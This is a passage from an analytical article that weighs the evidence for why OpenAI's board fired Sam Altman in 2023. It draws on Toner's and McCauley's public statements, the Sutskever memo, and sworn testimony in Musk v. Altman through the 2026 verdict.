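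Toner's last example explains the timing of the firing. She said two executives told the directors, mostly in October 2023, about their own experiences with Altman. They said they could not trust him, spoke of a "toxic atmosphere" and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, or that he would change. They also sent screenshots that they said showed him lying or being manipulative. The two were Sutskever and Murati, who have since given their own accounts under oath.

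The directors finally had written evidence from people who worked with Altman every day. But the evidence was one-sided because, as WilmerHale pointed out, the directors acted on it without asking Altman about it. Toner said that the executives' complaints "were not like casual conversations", and that the executives had since tried to "minimize what they told us". They may have been frightened because Altman was back in charge by then, or they may have thought their complaints had been used for more than they intended.

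She also answered the criticism about haste and secrecy. Once the directors had decided to replace Altman, she said, they were sure he would do everything he could to stop them if he found out, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. This is a believable reason for keeping the vote secret, but it doesn't explain as well why they never tested the evidence. They had discussed the complaints for several weeks and could have asked Altman about particular incidents without revealing that his job was at risk, though he might well have guessed.

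Toner said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, but that after years of this all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe" what he told them. The New Yorker's reporters reached a similar view of the evidence after speaking to more than a hundred people. Marantz told WNYC Studios that they had found no smoking gun, only a "small accumulation of detailed patterns of behavior". ChatGPT's launch is a weak example on its own, and Toner was asking listeners to trust that the examples she couldn't share were stronger.

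She also said that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, and that managers at Loopt, his own start-up, had twice asked its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She was citing press reports and had not witnessed either event. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has disputed the New Yorker's account of how Altman left the company.

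### The replies from Altman and the new board

The podcast's producers sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond, but Taylor responded instead. He said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated WilmerHale's list of causes that had played no part in the decision. He did not say that any of her examples was false. He also said that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Toner had argued in the interview that employees had wrongly heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some were afraid he would retaliate if they opposed him.

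That same month, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist arguing that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves, using OpenAI as their example. They accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight and wrote of a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. The phrase is close to what Toner said the two executives had told the board, so it probably shouldn't count as a separate accusation. But McCauley's name on the article showed that Toner was not alone in making the case publicly.

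Taylor and Summers rejected the claims in the same magazine on 30 May. They cited the WilmerHale review again and wrote that, in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

Taylor and Summers had heard WilmerHale's briefings and knew more than their readers did, so their confidence in Altman is some evidence in his favour. But their experience of him began after the firing. Commenters on *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who follow AI, pointed out that the dispute was over what he had told the previous board. A chief executive who had just lost his job over a lack of candour would naturally be careful with the next directors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and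 frequent critic of OpenAI, also doubted that Taylor and Summers had written their essay in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he defended the old directors' motives by noting that they had given up their seats and taken Altman back when the company was close to collapse.

Altman has since addressed the accusation in more general terms, telling the New Yorker that he had a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, and that it had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career. Farrow and Marantz also reported a tense call after the firing on which the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call recalled him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not remember this. These accounts differ considerably from Taylor and Summers' description of him as highly forthcoming,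 but neither amounts to an admission that he misled the board about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or safety.

In 2024, there was very little public evidence about whether Altman had lied to the board. Toner had made her accusations in a podcast and an article, OpenAI had answered with a summary that described no specific incidents, and most of the rest came from unnamed sources. The screenshots were still private, and the two executives who had complained were not repeating their complaints in public. Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* have since questioned the people involved under oath.

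## Sworn evidence from 2025 and 2026

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* showed Sutskever the memo he had sent the independent directors before the firing and questioned him about it under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman over its change from a nonprofit into a business. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, and the firing helped their case because four directors had already said so. At the trial the following spring, jurors heard from Toner, McCauley, Murati, Sutskever and Altman.

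### What the Sutskever memo said

Sutskever testified that he had been talking to the independent directors about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page document, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

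Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

The New Yorker's reporters gave a figure of about 70 pages, probably because they were counting more than one document. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes the 70 pages as memos about both Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever testified that he had also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. If both page counts are right, the Brockman memo was roughly 18 pages long.

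OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about parts of the Altman memo. A section called "Pitting People Against Each Other" concerned events before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, which Sutskever thought were unfair.

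Another section of the memo was about Jakub Pachocki, a research colleague. Sutskever said Altman had told the two of them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had reported a fuller version in March 2025, in an excerpt from her book about Altman. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, she wrote that Altman had promised each man that he would direct research, that the company lost months of productivity to the confusion, and that Sutskever then began looking to replace Altman. The memo called Altman's conduct lying. Altman, who has described himself as a manager who hates disappointing people, may have been trying not to disappoint either man, but they would have been misinformed either way.

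The memo also alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for criticising Altman. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, retells Hagey's account that for weeks Altman brought a human resources representative to his one-on-one meetings with Murati, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. If that is accurate, it is closer to the board's public charge than most of the office quarrels, because Altman would have been limiting what the directors could learn from one of his most senior executives.

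Finally, the memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", such as starting lots of new projects and turning people against each other.

### How much Sutskever knew first-hand

Lightcap had told Murati the story about Y Combinator, Murati had told Sutskever, and Sutskever had put it in a memo to the directors without checking it with Lightcap. Eddy also found that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and that Sutskever had not spoken to the people they concerned. "It didn't occur to me," Sutskever said, adding that he had "fully believed" what Murati gave him.

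The memo suggested that the directors talk to several other employees. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and he did not recall discussing it with the directors. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which is close to what WilmerHale had concluded.

Eddy asked him whether he had learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He then told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He regretted how he had investigated, but he did not retract his view, and at the trial he confirmed the memo's central charge again.

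Some parts of the memo are stronger evidence than others. Sutskever knew about the Pachocki episode himself. The screenshots don't depend on Murati's memory as the Y Combinator story does, but she chose which ones to pass on, and they would not show what people had said in person. The greater danger was that the directors would treat Murati as two separate sources. According to Hagey, Toner had been speaking to Murati directly, so the memo may have looked like independent confirmation, though much of it came from Murati too.

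### Why in November 2023

Sutskever's complaints predated the memo. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but would not call it planning, "because it didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after directors left in 2023.

This explains the date of the firing better than any theory about a sudden discovery or a product launch. It doesn't explain why the other three directors agreed with Sutskever, but they had complaints of their own by then. In Hagey's account, one director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the board took months to find out that Altman owned it. Soon afterwards Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested she talk to Murati.

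The independent directors do not seem to have been part of a plot, though Sutskever's long wait can make the firing look like one. Al-Sibai writes that they told Sutskever they were worried he might be a spy sent to test their loyalty to Altman. They would be unlikely to suspect this if they had been conspiring with him for a year.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition describes a less organised process, in which he thought about Altman's removal for a year and screenshots were requested once he was already talking to the directors.

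The deposition is also a useful check on Hagey's account, which relied on interviews with insiders. Sutskever said he had not spoken to her. He confirmed her statement that he had waited for the board to change. She also wrote that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, but he testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

### The Deployment Safety Board

The memo's best-documented allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. While the company was preparing the model, Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had decided it did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed new models before release. According to Al-Sibai, he made the claim on Slack, so there was a written record.

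Murati then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel. She testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). She passed screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department. She said "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). This is much better evidence than the 2023 leaks because Altman had made the statement to Murati herself, she had checked it at the time, and she was answering under penalty of perjury.

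Murati's check shows that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed, but it is weaker evidence of what Altman believed when he wrote to her. To show that he lied, someone would also have to establish what Kwon had told him. Kwon could have said something ambiguous or changed his mind, or Altman could have misheard a remark about what the law required as one about OpenAI's own rules.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB in the end. Sutskever did not know, nor did he know whether Altman had been for or against a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Molo went further at the trial and put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side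 was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained that he was giving opinions on facts Molo had asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that the review was skipped.

Murati was also not a director, and the board had accused Altman of misleading the board. Hagey reported an earlier episode that fits this charge better. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This may be what she meant in 2024 when she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. If Hagey's sources are right, the directors had caught him in a false statement about a subject they were supposed to supervise, and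 they could check the statement against the committee's decisions.

Hagey's account also suggests that the directors would not give examples in November 2023 because much of their evidence came from Murati, who was still working at OpenAI, and they did not want to expose her. Mowshowitz finds this only partly convincing, because the directors did not explain the firing to Murati either, even when they asked her to run the company.

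### Toner, McCauley and Murati at the trial

Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She said the pattern included Altman's lack of candour and his "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Resistance to oversight adds to the board's 2023 statement, because a chief executive can resist oversight without saying anything false, for example by delaying answers or discouraging colleagues from talking to directors.

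McCauley's deposition was similar. She spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders. She also described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun "copying" his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that she gave this culture of dishonesty as one of her reasons for voting to fire him.

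Both women lost their board seats over the decision and had their reputations to defend, so they had reason to present it as careful and necessary. They had also worked together on the decision and on the article in The Economist, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Still, their account has changed very little since the directors' first memo to staff.

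Murati's evidence was harder for Altman to dismiss because she had helped bring him back. When a lawyer asked whether, by the fall of 2023, she had found him candid and truthful, she replied, "Not always." She answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against each other. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that her main worry was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

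Murati's testimony doesn't strictly contradict her 2024 denial that she had sought Altman's removal. She could have told directors she thought Altman was dishonest without wanting them to fire him, and in Hagey's account Sutskever sent Toner to her. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", which is hard to reconcile with her having only offered feedback, though he did not necessarily mean that she agreed with him. Still, Murati supplied most of the screenshots for the memo recommending Altman's dismissal, so she contributed to his firing, whatever she hoped would happen.

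Toner said in her deposition, which iFeng quoted in Chinese, that Murati had been waiting that week to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that she herself would decide it.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, so she may gain if people think badly of Altman. But she had worked to bring him back, so describing him as untruthful did not obviously help her own reputation.

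### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever told the court that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His deposition describes the meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

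So he reversed his vote without changing his opinion of Altman's honesty. He preferred a company run by a chief executive he considered dishonest to no company at all. This helps explain why, in his 2023 post, he said he regretted taking part but did not say whether the charge was true.

Molo suspected that money had played a part. Sutskever denied having worried about his shares that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him a reason to want Altman back in 2023. They also gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI's chief executive in court, but he told jurors that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but it is hard to believe that its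 prospects matter more to him than his stake in OpenAI.

### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected the witnesses' description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

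Altman's general denial is little help in judging particular incidents. But a "pattern" is hard to disprove, and the directors had never given him the chance to answer its parts one by one. The other witnesses' testimony also helped him. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts, and both he and Murati had wanted Altman back within days. A reasonable person could conclude that Altman was a disorganised manager who told people what they wanted to hear, and that colleagues who resented this described everything he did in the worst terms. This reading is less persuasive for the safety approvals and for what he allegedly told directors about one another, because there he would have been misstating facts, not just avoiding a decision.

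Altman had more at stake than any other witness, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job. Altman also confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, his former employer, though he has said he has no direct shares. Toner had complained in 2024 about his claim to have no financial interest in the company, citing the Startup Fund. The Y Combinator interest may be minor, but it means the claim needed at least some qualification.

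### The talks with Anthropic

Eddy, questioning Sutskever for OpenAI's side, suggested another explanation. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. She then asked about the merger talks held the weekend after the firing.

Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He said Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, joined a later call and were excited about the idea. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director.

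The merger could have been a motive only if the directors had it in mind before they voted. Sutskever had heard only speculation about contact between Anthropic and board members that month. On Friday the directors made Murati interim chief executive, which would have been a strange choice if they meant to hand the company to the Amodeis. By the time they talked to Anthropic, OpenAI's staff were in revolt and the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, did not want the merger, and his memo had criticised Altman for failing to stand up to Dario Amodei.

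The talks show that Toner was willing to see a competitor take over OpenAI, and Altman's supporters can fairly ask how hard she would have fought to preserve it. But the talks are evidence more about how the directors handled the crisis than about why they fired Altman.

### The verdict

Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyers returned to the firing in their closing arguments and argued that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. Musk had an interest in jurors believing this because his AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to hurt a rival.

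On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation. They decided that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, which Fortune (2026) gave as three years in this case. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have decided differently, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) reported her saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

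Altman won the case because the jury found that Musk had missed his deadline to sue. The jury never ruled on whether Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit, and it did not need to decide why the board had fired him. Some readers took the verdict as a vindication of Altman, but jurors could have reached it even if they believed all of Toner's and Murati's testimony.
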